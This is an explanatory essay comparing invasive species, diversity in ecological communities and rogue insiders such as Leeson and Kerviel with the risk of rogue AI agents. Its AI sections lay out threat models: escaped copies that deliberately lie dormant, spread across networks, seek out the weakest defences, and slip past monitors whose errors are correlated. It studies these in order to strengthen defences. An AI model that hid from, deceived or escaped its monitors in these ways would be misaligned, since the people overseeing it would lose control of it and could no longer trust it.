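AI monitors come closest to meeting the third condition, since checking an action may take only a little computing time. They could also check repeatedly, as bees do. Repetition helps much less when all the monitors rely on the same cue, because a forgery that gets past one will probably get past the rest. A hive loses little when bees destroy one of the queen's eggs by mistake, because she soon lays another. Stopping a harmless AI agent does little harm only if whoever deployed it has saved its work and can restart it.

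Someone also has to decide what happens after an alarm. *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies* notes that, in research on people, costly punishment is more likely to succeed when the group coordinates it. A honeybee can eat an egg without permission or help, but an AI monitor can stop another agent only if its operator has given it that power. A monitor with that power could do great damage if it defected.

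## What decides whether an introduced species takes over?

The Cape honeybee clone began to destroy other bees' colonies only after beekeepers had carried Cape bees north. People have moved thousands of other species around the world, on purpose or by accident, and most have done no documented harm. Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2023) wrote *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* for IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses evidence on biodiversity. They count more than 37,000 species that have settled outside their native range with human help, and class about 3,500 of these as *invasive*, meaning that they have spread and that studies have found harm.

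### Five stages

An introduced species has to pass through several stages before it does damage:

1. *Transport*: people carry it out of its native range, for example in a ship's ballast water.
2. *Introduction*: it escapes, or someone releases it, in the new place.
3. *Establishment*: it forms a population that lasts without further arrivals.
4. *Spread*: the population expands into new areas.
5. *Impact*: it harms native species, crops or people.

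Most introductions fail. The animal may die in the ship's hold, arrive in the wrong climate or never find a mate. Many species that do establish themselves stay where they landed or spread without much effect.

In 1996 the ecologists Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter summed this up in the *tens rule*. About one introduced species in ten establishes itself, and about one in ten of those becomes a pest, or about 1% overall. They made an exception for insects and other organisms that people release to control weeds. According to *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, 61% of these established themselves and 32% controlled the weed, partly because people released so many individuals.

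Later tests found much higher rates for some animals, including mammals and birds (Jeschke 2008, *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds*). Resilience Alliance's *Mammals better invaders than birds* reports that, in Jeschke's data, 79% of introduced mammal species established themselves and 63% of those became invasive. So about 50% of introduced mammal species became invasive, compared with the rule's 1%.

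The ecologist Daniel Simberloff replied that such tests are inadequate because many failed introductions go unreported. If records showed eight successes in ten introductions, but another 90 had failed without being recorded, the true success rate would be 8%. This is probably a smaller problem for deer than for beetles, because people seldom introduce deer unknowingly.

A species' record elsewhere predicts its success better than any general rule. *Contrasting determinants for the introduction and establishment success of exotic birds* found that, among bird species introduced to Taiwan, 59% of those that had already invaded at least two countries established themselves, compared with 23% of the rest.

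### The number of arrivals

*Propagule pressure* is the number of individuals people introduce and how often they do so. *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) combined 56 studies and found that larger introductions were more likely to succeed. In the experimental studies, each tenfold increase in founders multiplied the odds of establishment by about 11. If ten founders had a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4), a hundred would have about a 74% chance.

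If each founder succeeded or failed independently, the same increase would raise the chance to 89%. The difference may arise because founders released together face the same weather and predators, so they tend to fail together.

Most of the improvement came between 10 and 100 founders. Cassey and colleagues therefore advise keeping releases below ten individuals, although they warn that this doesn't remove the risk. *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions* lists 67 releases of just two birds, of which 18 (27%) succeeded. Releases of up to ten birds did no better. The true success rate for pairs may be lower, because failed releases may often have gone unrecorded, but the 18 successes show that two birds can be enough.

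Governments can reduce propagule pressure without knowing which species would succeed. *Biological invasions*, a global assessment from August 2025, reports that the European Union's ban on importing caged birds after the 2005 bird flu epidemic greatly reduced the trade from other continents. But trade in captive-bred birds within Europe continues and could cause new introductions.

### Missing enemies and naive prey

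An introduced species may leave behind the predators and parasites that kept its numbers down, which ecologists call *enemy release*. *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining* (Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues, 2012) found more evidence for this idea than for the tens rule. But enemy release seems to be a secondary cause, because large introductions do best even though small groups of founders are the most likely to leave their parasites behind (*Parasites as Drivers and Passengers of Human-Mediated Biological Invasions*).

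The residents may also be *naive*, with no defences against a kind of predator they have never met. Newcomers can be naive too. *Prey naïveté rather than enemy release* studied a North American spider in Europe and found that its unfamiliarity with a native predator mattered more than any release from enemies. Despite this disadvantage, the spider has spread more than 1,000 km across Europe in under 50 years.

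### The lag before spread

Some invaders stay rare for decades before they spread. One study estimated average lags in Europe of 170 years for trees and 131 years for shrubs. According to *Short Lag Times for Invasive Tropical Plants*, those figures are rough because researchers inferred them from the gap between a plant's first appearance on a planting list and its first in a catalogue of wild plants, and such catalogues may come out decades apart. Experimental plantings in Hawai'i showed much shorter lags.

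Some apparent lags are just the early part of steady growth. If a population starts with one founder, doubles every year and goes unnoticed until it reaches 100,000, it will seem not to be growing for about 17 years. In *Why do some invasive species start to succeed only after a delay?*, Hawks gives the example of the Mediterranean fruit fly, which may have lived in California for more than 50 years before people discovered it in 1975.

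Other lags end because conditions change. Roy and colleagues note that a species may start spreading quickly when a competitor disappears or when an animal that can carry its seeds arrives. The ornamental shrub *Lantana camara* had some kind of lag. *Human Activities and Climate Separately Influence the Global Dispersal and Colonization Potential* (2026) reports that it had been recorded as invasive in eight countries or regions by 1960, 24 by 2000 and more than 120 by 2025. Better record-keeping may explain part of the rise.

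Not every introduced species has a lag, though. *Multiple introductions and population structure during the rapid expansion* found none for Sahara mustard in North America. By the study's figures, the plant's range doubled about every 3.7 years.

### The brown tree snake on Guam

The brown tree snake probably reached the Pacific island of Guam soon after the Second World War, in military cargo from a navy base on Manus Island (Stars and Stripes, 2004). The invasion likely began with a handful of snakes, according to *Scientists Reveal How a Group of Inbred Snakes Took Over* (Prada, 2026). Inbreeding often weakens such small populations, but researchers found more than 19,000 structural variants in the snake's DNA, which are places where long stretches are missing, added or rearranged. *How inbred brown tree snakes took over Guam* (University at Buffalo, 2026) describes this as unexpected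 diversity, which may help explain how the snakes did so well.

Guam's birds had evolved without snake predators and had no protective behaviour against them. The birds began to disappear in the mid-1960s, according to the US Geological Survey page *Extinctions and Loss of Species from Guam*. Researchers first suspected disease and pesticides. The snake hunts at night and lives in trees, and few people believed it could empty a forest of birds.

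About 40 years after the brown tree snake reached Guam, Savidge argued in *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake* (1987) that it had caused the decline of the island's forest birds. Birds had vanished from each area as the snake spread there. When she set traps baited with live birds, snakes took many of the bait birds where wild birds had declined, but few or none where wild bird populations were stable.

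A predator that depends on one kind of prey usually declines as the prey runs out, which can give the last survivors a chance to recover. Guam's snakes also ate small lizards, which remained abundant, so plenty of snakes were left to hunt the last birds. Nine of the 11 native forest bird species disappeared from the island. The two that remain are the Micronesian starling and the Mariana swiftlet (Island Conservation, 2026).

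The snakes also climb into electrical equipment and cause power cuts, which cost Guam $4.5 million a year according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2025). Control programs now mainly try to stop the snakes from reaching other islands. The Department of the Interior's *Assistant Secretary Cantor Meets Hawai’i Lt. Governor Sylvia Luke* (2024) announced $3.66 million for the year's work. Trappers remove thousands of snakes a year from Guam's airport and seaport. If the snake became established in Hawai'i, it could cause $593 million to $2.14 billion in damage a year.

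Clearing Guam itself of snakes is far harder. USGS reports that volunteers and staff had removed 153 snakes from one park by September 2025. Stars and Stripes put the density in the island's forests at 30 snakes per acre, so about five acres of forest would hold that many.

### A mussel in Darwin harbour

In 1999, divers found the Caribbean black-striped mussel in Cullen Bay, a 12.5-hectare marina in Darwin, Australia. It had probably arrived less than six months earlier. The authorities quickly closed off the bay and poisoned it with bleach and copper sulphate, and nobody has seen the mussel there since.

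Roy and colleagues report that most attempts to eradicate or contain invaders in the sea have failed. The response in Darwin was unusual because it came early and the authorities could isolate the water. The chemicals used there also kill much besides mussels, which people will accept in one marina but are unlikely to accept along a whole coast.

### How area and delay affect eradication

Conservationists have usually succeeded when they tried to eradicate invasive animals from islands. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,550 attempts on 998 islands, most of them against rats and other mammals. It reports a success rate of 88%, excluding unfinished attempts and 167 cases in which the species later came back. Counting those 167 as failures lowers the rate to 78%. Most of the islands were small, and half of the successful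 rat eradications covered about ten hectares or less. On inhabited islands the reported rate was 82%.

Insects, plants and plant diseases are harder to remove. Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues (2012), in *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns*, analysed 173 campaigns against them, of which 51% succeeded. An algorithm found that the type of habitat best separated successes from failures. Campaigns in man-made places did better than those in natural or semi-natural ones, and 92% of those in greenhouses succeeded. When the algorithm started instead with factors that managers can partly control, the best dividing line was an infested area of 4,905 hectares, or a square about seven kilometres on each side.

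| Campaign | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Infested area below 4,905 hectares | 66.7% |
| Infested area above 4,905 hectares | 32.5% |
| Above 4,905 hectares, begun within 11 months | 46.6% |
| Above 4,905 hectares, begun later | 15.2% |

For infestations below 4,905 hectares, the rate approached 90% when authorities banned the movement of plants or equipment that might carry the pest.

The evidence on delay is weaker than the table suggests. *When are eradication campaigns successful?* (Pluess, Cannon and colleagues, 2012), an earlier analysis by the same team, covered 136 campaigns and found that the extent of the infestation affected success but the delay did not. About three quarters of those campaigns had started within a year, so there were few late starts to compare. Delay may matter mainly because it gives the infestation time to grow. Both analyses counted unfinished campaigns as failures,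 which probably exaggerates the effect of area, since large campaigns take longer.

Eradication can sometimes succeed even over a large area. Britain eliminated the coypu, a South American rodent, from about 19,000 square kilometres. But control that starts late is often long and difficult. Heaton (2026) reports in *Bring In The Cavalry* that the National Guard joined the effort against coqui frogs on the Hawaiian island of O'ahu in November 2026.

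### The worldwide damage

Roy and colleagues estimate that invasive species cost the world more than $423 billion in 2019, and that the cost has quadrupled every decade since 1970. Damage made up 92% of the 2019 total, and spending on control made up the other 8%. Invasive species contributed to 60% of recorded extinctions and were the only cause of 16%. Of the extinctions caused mainly by invasive species, 90% happened on islands. They conclude that prevention and preparedness are the most cost-effective options, yet 83% of countries have no national law specifically on invasive species.

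### Would a rogue AI behave like an invader?

A low success rate for each arrival gives little protection if arrivals continue, whether they are alien species or rogue AI instances. Researchers record about 200 newly established alien species a year. If about 9% of them turn out to be invasive, the same share as among the 37,000 recorded so far, that adds about 18 invasive species a year. An AI instance that can copy itself doesn't need a mate, so it may avoid one of the most common problems of a lone founder.

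AI defenders can adapt to a new threat much faster than Guam's birds could. Once engineers understand an attack, they can update thousands of systems in a day. But they have to identify the cause first, and a company might blame human hackers for a rogue agent's thefts for months, just as researchers on Guam first suspected that disease was killing the birds.

A rogue AI could show a lag for any of the reasons that species do. If its copies doubled every hour, the 17 quiet years in the earlier example would become 17 hours. A lag that depends on outside conditions could last much longer. An agent might survive on a few forgotten computers, unable to do much, until cheaper chips or a newly discovered software flaw let it spread. Unlike a plant, it could also stay quiet on purpose. A quiet period would therefore be poor evidence that an escaped AI had failed.

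The closest equivalent of area is probably the number of separate places from which a rogue AI could start again, including running copies, stored weights and stolen accounts. It also matters who controls those places. A thousand copies in one data centre are like mussels in a closed marina, because one operator can shut them all down. They may be easier to remove than ten copies on ten networks, each with a different owner in a different country.

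Defenders would have to find every such place. If they had a 99% chance of clearing each one, independently of the others, they would clear all of them 90% of the time with ten places, 37% of the time with a hundred, and about once in 23,000 attempts with a thousand. Cutting connections between networks early would limit the number of places, much as the ban on moving plants and equipment helped contain pests.

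## Does diversity protect a community from an intruder?

The species that already live in a place also affect whether a newcomer succeeds there. In *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants* (1958), the English ecologist Charles Elton argued that communities with many species resist invaders better than communities with few. Ecologists call resistance from resident species, as opposed to climate or soil, *biotic resistance*.

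### Two ways that diversity could help

*Biodiversity increases resistance of grasslands against plant invasions under multiple environmental changes* distinguishes two ways diversity can help a community resist a newcomer. In a *complementarity effect*, species with different needs together use more of the available resources, so less remains for the newcomer. In a *selection effect*, a community with more species is more likely to include one that competes strongly with that newcomer. The same reasoning applies to the newcomer's enemies, such as animals that eat it.

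The logistic model illustrates complementarity. Suppose an empty place could support 1,000 intruders, and the residents permanently use the resources that 600 of them would need. A few intruders will then multiply at about 40% of their maximum rate, and their population will level off at 400. If additional resident species raise resource use to what 950 intruders would need, the growth rate falls to about 5% of the maximum and the population levels off at 50. In this model, the intruders fail entirely only if the residents use all the resources.

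To illustrate the selection effect, suppose one species in ten can stop the intruder. A community of one randomly chosen species has a 10% chance of including one that can, a community of ten has a 65% chance, and a community of 24 has a 92% chance. The right species would stop the intruder just as well on its own, so diversity helps here only because nobody knows in advance which species that is.

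### Sea squirts on plastic tiles

In the summer of 1998, Jay Stachowicz, Robert Whitlatch and Richard Osman tested Elton's idea on animals that live attached to docks in Long Island Sound, Connecticut. They grew sea squirts and similar animals on small plastic tiles, then combined the tiles into communities with different numbers of species. They added an invasive sea squirt and photographed the communities every week. In *Revisiting Stachowicz et al. 1999* (Sridhar, 2021), Stachowicz recalls that he did not know what to expect, because a greater variety of residents might also have helped the invader.

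Invaders did worse in communities with more species. Stachowicz and Byrnes (2006), in *Species diversity, invasion success, and ecosystem functioning*, explain that space was the scarce resource. Every species declined at some point in the season, but at different times, so in a diverse community another species was usually there to fill the gap. When the researchers kept the number of species constant and varied the open space, as little as two weeks of it could increase invasion success about tenfold.

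Weekly counts of young animals settling on bare panels suggest that the same mechanism could work over a wider area. In 1998 the most prolific species settled densely enough to fill bare space during only nine weeks, while all the species together did so during 21.

### Weeds in grassland plots

Kennedy, Naeem and colleagues (2002), in *Biodiversity as a barrier to ecological invasion*, studied 147 plots in Minnesota, each three metres square and planted with one to 24 grassland species drawn at random from a pool of 24. After three years of weeding, they left a small part of each plot unweeded for two years and mapped about 53,000 plants there. They analysed the 13 non-native species that had invaded, mostly as seeds from nearby fields.

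Invaders covered 91% less ground in 24-species plots than in single-species plots in 1997, and 96% less in 1998. Fewer invaders established themselves in the diverse plots, and the largest invaders there were smaller. The diverse plots were also more crowded, and invaders tended to grow in the less crowded spots. Even among plots with 24 species, crowding helped predict how much ground invaders covered. Kennedy and colleagues could not determine how much of the protection came from complementarity and how much from selection.

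Other grassland experiments have had similar results. *Biodiversity increases resistance of grasslands against plant invasions under multiple environmental changes* combined 1,010 observations from 25 studies and found that more diverse grasslands were more resistant to plant invasions.

### Bacteria that starve a pathogen

An experiment with gut bacteria distinguished the effect of having many species from the effect of having particular ones. Spragge, Bakkeren and colleagues (2023), in *Microbiome diversity protects against pathogens by nutrient blocking*, screened 100 strains for their ability to limit two disease-causing bacteria, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and *Salmonella*. In a harder test, each of the ten best strains gave little or no protection on its own, but all ten together cut *Klebsiella* more than a thousandfold and *Salmonella* about a hundredfold. The ten worst strains together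 gave almost no protection.

Much of the protection depended on a harmless strain of *E. coli*, a relative of both pathogens that eats many of the same nutrients. Neither *E. coli* alone nor the other species without it had much effect, but together they left the pathogens almost nothing to eat. To test this explanation, the researchers added galactitol, a substance that the pathogens and *E. coli* can eat but the other residents cannot. When they replaced the *E. coli* with a version that could not absorb galactitol, this one unused nutrient was enough to let the pathogens grow, and the protection disappeared.

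Communities whose diets overlapped equally with the pathogen's protected about equally well, even when they had different numbers of species. Adding species helped because it usually increased the overlap. The same pattern appeared in mice, although mice needed more species for good protection.

*Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities* reports that invaders succeeded more often in more diverse communities, contrary to Elton's prediction. Researchers assembled 17 communities, each from 20 species of bacteria, and introduced randomly chosen invaders, only 7% of which succeeded. Since every community started with 20 species, the differences in diversity came from how many species coexisted. Conditions that let many residents coexist may also let an invader survive.

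### The invasion paradox

Surveys of large regions usually find more introduced species in places that have more native ones. Most small experiments find the opposite, and ecologists call this conflict the *invasion paradox*. Levine and D'Antonio argued in *Elton revisited* (1999) that the surveys most likely reflect differences between places, because conditions such as plentiful resources suit both natives and invaders.

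Both patterns can be true at once. Suppose a fertile valley has 100 native species and 20 introduced ones, while a dry hillside has 30 native and 5 introduced. A survey of the two would find more introduced species where there are more natives. But if the valley lost half its native species, its introduced species might increase from 20 to 30. Stachowicz and Byrnes explain that surveys identify the places with the most invaders, while experiments show what happens when a place loses some of its residents.

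Some residents also help newcomers, for example by creating surfaces that other animals can live on. In field surveys of docks and similar places, Stachowicz and Byrnes found that biotic resistance seemed important only where space was scarce and these habitat-forming species were rare. They note that space is commonly scarce in experimental communities but may be scarce less often in nature.

Even where resistance works, it seldom keeps invaders out altogether. *Meta-analysis of biotic resistance to exotic plant invasions* (Levine, Adler and Yelenik, 2004) combined experiments on plants and found that competitors and plant-eating animals both made it harder for individual invaders to establish themselves, but found little evidence that either repelled invasions completely. They mostly limited how common the invaders became, as in the logistic example, where residents that used 95% of the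 resources still left room for 50 intruders.

Diversity does not always protect a community from an intruder. Beshai, Truong and colleagues (2022) studied marine animals that live attached to surfaces in *Biotic resistance or invasional meltdown*. Fewer exotic species established themselves when more species were already present, but diversity did not reduce their dominance. A community can therefore keep out most kinds of invader and still lose much of its space to the few that get in.

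### What counts as diversity among AI systems?

A thousand instances of one model are more like a field of wheat than a meadow, because they all have the same weights. For defence against a rogue AI, systems are diverse if they have different weights, training data, developers and oversight. Two products with different names may run on the same model, in which case they add little diversity.

The biological experiments suggest how real diversity could help. If all of a company's monitors run on one model, a faulty update could disable them all and leave an opening like the two weeks of bare space in Long Island Sound. Monitors from different suppliers would be less likely to fail together, but they would also have to guard whatever a rogue AI needs. If ten excellent monitors all ignore the same forgotten cloud account, a rogue AI could use it, just as an invading bacterium can feed on galactitol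 when the resident gut bacteria cannot.

In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) propose assessing the risk from AI with three indicators derived from theoretical ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems. Such indicators need good measurements. To apply even the logistic example to AI, someone would have to estimate how much computing power a rogue AI could use, how much of it other systems already occupy, and whether those systems would keep it if the rogue AI tried to take it.

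### How similar are different models' mistakes?

In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many institutions rely on the same algorithm, for instance to choose whom to hire. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they argued that each employer may do best by adopting the shared algorithm, yet society can end up worse off than if employers made noisier but independent judgements. An applicant whom the algorithm wrongly rejects has no other employer to turn to. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), Bommasani and colleagues extended the argument in 2022 to foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build many products.

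*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the problem among language models that forecast the answers to 50 questions. When copies of the same model worked separately, their errors had an average correlation of 0.68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. The figure was 0.59 for Llama models and 0.83 for Mistral models. The number of independent forecasters that would be worth as much as *N* correlated ones is

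*N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. With *N* = 10 and ρ = 0.68, the answer is about 1.4. Ten honest agents in a simulated betting market were right 68% of the time, slightly less often than a single agent working alone, at 70%.

As its title indicates, the paper identifies preference optimisation, which trains models to give the kinds of answer people prefer, as the cause. Many developers use some form of it, so models bought from different companies may not make independent errors.

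Jo (2026) notes in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that separately trained models often give strikingly similar responses in writing, image generation and decision-making. But he argues that how much monoculture researchers find depends on which models and questions they include, and on how much agreement they expect from independent models. Suppose two models each get 10 of 100 questions wrong, and they have eight of those questions in common. If their errors were independent and every question were equally hard, they would share only about one. But if almost any model would get those eight questions wrong, little of the agreement would be unusual relative to a baseline that accounts for difficulty.

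The choice of baseline matters less to a defender, because an attack that every monitor misses gets through whatever the reason. If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.68, as in the forecasting experiment, about 7% get past both, so the second monitor adds much less protection. Monitoring is a different task from forecasting, though, so the correlation could be higher or lower.

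Greater diversity doesn't necessarily require worse models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* describes research showing that many tasks have a range of equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. A company could therefore choose monitors partly for how rarely they make the same mistakes.

### When diversity makes things worse

Each additional developer is another chance for training to go wrong, much as higher propagule pressure gives an invasive species more chances to establish itself. Suppose each developer's model has an independent 2% chance of a flaw that makes it defect. The table compares two worlds, one where a single developer supplies every AI system and one where ten developers each supply a tenth of them.

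| What a catastrophe requires | Risk with one developer | Risk with ten developers |
|---|---|---|
| At least one defecting model | 2% | 18% |
| Defection by models that supply at least half of all systems | 2% | Less than 1 in a million |

If one defecting model is enough to cause a catastrophe, having ten developers instead of one makes a catastrophe about nine times as likely. If a catastrophe requires half of all systems to defect, having ten developers makes it very unlikely. People who disagree about whether one rogue AI is enough should therefore also disagree about whether having more developers is safer.

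As with a cell's safeguards, a shared fault would undo most of this protection. A 1% chance that flawed training data made all ten models defect would raise the tiny figure in the table to about 1%. The 2% figure may also be too low for the larger group, since some of the additional developers might be less careful.

Differences in oversight can help or hurt, depending on whether a rogue AI has to get past every defence or only one. If two different monitors check the same action, it has to fool both. But if ten companies each protect their own computers in a different way, it may need to get into only one company. With a 5% chance of getting past each company's defences, independently of the others, it would have a 40% chance of getting into at least one. It could also look for the weakest company first. If every company installed the same pair of different monitors, none would rely on a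 single weak monitor, but a rogue AI that learned to fool both could get into every company.

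## How have lone insiders brought down large institutions?

An insider already has a job at the institution, a password and the trust of colleagues, so they don't have to get past its defences as an intruder would. Companies give many AI agents similar access. The best-documented insiders are *rogue traders*, employees who secretly gamble with their employer's money. One of them, Nick Leeson, destroyed Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank, in February 1995. Two later traders lost more at bigger banks, but both banks survived.

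### How Leeson broke Barings

Leeson became general manager and head trader of Barings' futures business in Singapore in 1992. A *future* is a contract to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. Traders put down only a small deposit, so a modest change in price can cost them far more than they paid, an effect called *leverage*. Leeson's official work carried little risk, because he was meant to buy contracts in Singapore and sell matching ones in Osaka, or the reverse, whenever the prices differed slightly.

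That July, the Board of Banking Supervision published the official inquiry's findings in its *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). Leeson began unauthorised trading almost as soon as he took the post, according to the Chancellor's statement to Parliament on the report (Hansard, 1995). He ran both the front office, which makes trades, and the back office, which records and settles them. He had also installed the back-office system, according to Euromoney's *Why Barings was doomed*. He could therefore make a losing trade, move it to a secret account numbered 88888, and report a profit to London.

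Futures exchanges demand cash as a position loses value, so Leeson needed a steady supply of money. The bank's London office sent it without checking his requests against known trades. Managers there generally believed they were lending to clients, and did not ask why only about £31 million of collateral backed more than £300 million of loans. The Independent put the total sent to Singapore at £760 million, more than twice the bank's capital.

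Barings had several warnings:

- In August 1994 its internal auditors advised that Leeson should stop running the back office. Barings did not carry out the advice.
- On 11 January 1995 the Singapore exchange complained that nobody could explain a $100 million shortfall in account 88888 while Leeson was away, as The Independent reported.
- On 13 February the head of group risk control dismissed a $75 million discrepancy as an "operational error".

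By then Leeson was betting that Japanese shares would rise, that Japanese government bonds would fall, and that share prices would stay fairly steady. Shares fell, sometimes sharply, and in the last two weeks of February all three bets lost money. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) puts Barings' recorded capital at about £350 million, the figure used in the last column.

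| Date | Total hidden loss | Loss as a share of £350 million |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1993 | Over £20 million | About 6% |
| End of 1994 | Over £200 million | About 60% |
| 27 February 1995 | £827 million | 236% |
| After closing all the trades | £927 million | 265% |

Leeson lost a quarter of the final total on a single day, about as much as he had lost by the end of 1994. The inquiry, as quoted in The Independent, concluded that Barings could probably have averted collapse by acting at any time before February. It could not establish Leeson's motives or whether he had acted alone, because he declined to co-operate and legal obstacles kept some Singapore documents from the investigators.

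One defector destroyed Barings, but the financial system around it contained most of the damage. The Dutch bank ING took over Barings, and the government spent no public money on a rescue.

### Larger losses at larger banks

In the first 18 days of January 2008, Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, built up a €49 billion bet that share prices would rise. The bank discovered the bet that weekend and sold the whole position over the next three days, at a loss of €6.4 billion. Kerviel had also hidden a profit of €1.5 billion from 2007, so the net loss was €4.9 billion. Kweku Adoboli, who traded in London for the Swiss bank UBS, lost $2.3 billion in 2011. Leeson's loss of £927 million was worth about $1.5 billion in 1995.

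A bank's capital absorbs losses before the bank fails. Shortly before their losses, Société Générale had about €30 billion of capital and UBS had about $55 billion, measured by shareholders' equity, the owners' stake in the bank.

| Bank | Loss | Capital | Loss ÷ capital | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barings, 1995 | £927 million | About £350 million | 2.65 | Collapsed |
| Société Générale, 2008 | €4.9 billion | About €30 billion | 0.16 | Survived |
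| UBS, 2011 | $2.3 billion | About $55 billion | 0.04 | Survived |

The three capital figures may be based on slightly different definitions, but the gap is too wide for that to matter. Even with half as much capital, Société Générale would have lost only a third of it and UBS about a twelfth.

Société Générale survived because it could afford the loss. The traders' skill at deception does not explain the outcomes, since Kerviel's methods were more elaborate than Leeson's. Leeson relied mainly on one secret account, and staff in London had some information about it that nobody analysed. Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the final report of the bank's own inspectors, counts 947 fictitious trades that hid Kerviel's positions and another 115 pairs that hid his earnings.

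Whether Société Générale and Barings survived their rogue traders depended on how large the losses were relative to the bank's capital when someone intervened. Société Générale found Kerviel's €49 billion bet in time. The bet was larger than the bank's capital, but share prices would have had to fall by more than 60% to use all of that capital up. Barings could have survived too if it had stopped Leeson a month earlier.

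### Why 74 alerts did not stop Kerviel

The inspectors at Société Générale found 74 email exchanges, which they called alerts, in which control staff had noticed something wrong with Kerviel's trades. They linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and found no link for the other ten.

If each of the 64 linked alerts had an independent 5% chance of leading to a proper investigation, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 96%. The real alerts were not independent, because Kerviel could dispose of them in much the same way. He often gave his false trades a start date far in the future, since the bank would not ask anyone to confirm them until a few days before that date. If someone queried a trade, he cancelled it and entered another. This removed the discrepancy, and the control staff considered the query closed. He also lied, and forged emails seven times.

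The staff mostly followed their procedures, but the procedures did not require them to look for patterns in cancelled trades or to report large anomalies to their superiors. Kerviel varied his false trades so that he dealt with different departments, and no one put all the alerts together. The futures exchange Eurex wrote twice in November 2007 to ask about his trading, but his manager failed to react. He was finally exposed by a check on how much capital the bank needed to hold in case its trading partners defaulted.

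Kerviel insisted that his superiors knew what he was doing. They denied it, and the inspectors believed them. Mediapart describes a later report that found the superiors' ignorance "barely plausible" given the number of alerts in 2007. If Kerviel was right, the alerts failed because managers tolerated the trading, and better detection would not have helped much.

UBS reviewed its defences in July 2008 because of Kerviel, according to the *Final Notice* (2012) in which the FSA, Britain's financial regulator, fined the bank £29.7 million. The reviewers suggested looking more closely at the part of the business where Adoboli worked. In a 2010 follow-up, the bank decided that this was unnecessary because a recent audit had covered his desk. Adoboli had been concealing trades since December 2008.

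UBS's supervisory software generated many alerts, but a lot of them went to the wrong people. Reports on cancelled and late trades in Adoboli's main product went to a supervisor who no longer oversaw him. The equivalent reports for futures did not work until 26 August 2011, and then went only to the traders. Junior staff were used to discrepancies from his desk and no longer found them suspicious.

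### Ten minutes in a locked cockpit

Rogue traders need time to build up losses, but some insiders can do irreversible harm almost at once. On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf waited until the captain left the cockpit, then locked him out and deliberately flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. According to the *Final Report* (2016) of the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, the descent began about half a minute after the captain left and lasted just over ten minutes.

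People noticed the problem quickly. An air traffic controller questioned the aircraft's altitude within three minutes, and someone asked to enter the cockpit less than a minute later. But nobody outside the cockpit could take control, and the door, built to withstand attack by hijackers, protected the insider.

Doctors had known that the co-pilot was ill, and one had recommended hospital treatment two weeks earlier, but neither they nor he had told the airline that he was unfit to fly. The investigators suggested that he probably feared losing his licence, and that German rules were unclear about when doctors could break confidentiality.

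Three days after the crash, EASA (2015), the European Union's aviation safety agency, recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or find an equivalent safeguard. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the agency relaxed this in July 2016 and let each airline decide after assessing the risks. In May 2026, EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) restored the two-person rule as the preferred approach, though still not as a legal requirement.

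EASA says that experience in the United States, China, Japan and some European airlines has not shown that requiring a second person in the cockpit creates new risks that outweigh the danger of a pilot locked outside, even though the rule lets in more people who might be dangerous. Its main concern in 2026 was a lone pilot who falls ill, but the same precaution also addresses a lone pilot who intends harm. The second person does not have to be able to fly, so a flight attendant can do the job, which includes operating the door and calling for help.

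### What the insiders had in common

All four insiders controlled something that should have restrained them. Leeson ran the back office, and the co-pilot controlled the cockpit door lock. Adoboli's desk received the reports on its own futures trades. Kerviel's manager left in January 2007, and for two and a half months nobody effectively supervised the desk. In March Kerviel approved the earnings of his own main trading account, and by the end of the month his hidden positions totaled €5.5 billion.

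Each could also do far more damage than his rank suggested, the traders because they used leverage and the co-pilot because he was alone at the controls.

The traders' apparent success also protected them. Leeson's supposedly low-risk trading at one point brought in over 60% of the revenue from Barings' worldwide derivatives business. Kerviel's declared earnings rose from €7 million to €43 million in a year. He attributed €25 million of that to trading for the bank itself, but his authorised trading of that kind could explain only about €3 million. Adoboli's desk earned $9 million in all of 2010 and $52 million in the second quarter of 2011 alone. A sudden rise in profit without a matching rise in permitted risk should have prompted an investigation, but it made the traders look talented instead.

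Their superiors had reasons not to look too closely. Barings' draft accounts for 1994 showed a profit of £102 million after the bank had set aside the same amount for bonuses. Leeson had hidden £185 million of losses that year, so the true profit before bonuses was only about £19 million. At UBS, Adoboli's desk broke its risk limits four times in just over three weeks. After one breach, its supervisor congratulated the desk on the day's profit and reminded it to ask permission in future. Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008) records that Kerviel also hoped to gain, asking for a €600,000 bonus for 2007 and obtaining €300,000.

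The Germanwings case suggests that false signs of success and supervisors who profit matter mainly in slow disasters, where an insider has to keep people from intervening for months. An insider who can finish in ten minutes needs only access and a way to keep others out.

### Insiders who are caught early

These cases are famous because the insiders got so far. If a manager spots a trader's false entry on the first day, the trader probably loses his job and the bank has little reason to publicise it. Even large losses can be forgotten. Mitsubishi lost about $320 million in 2019 through what it alleged was one trader's unauthorised oil trading, according to BusinessLIVE's *Mitsubishi trader loses $320m in dubious deals in oil derivatives* (2019).

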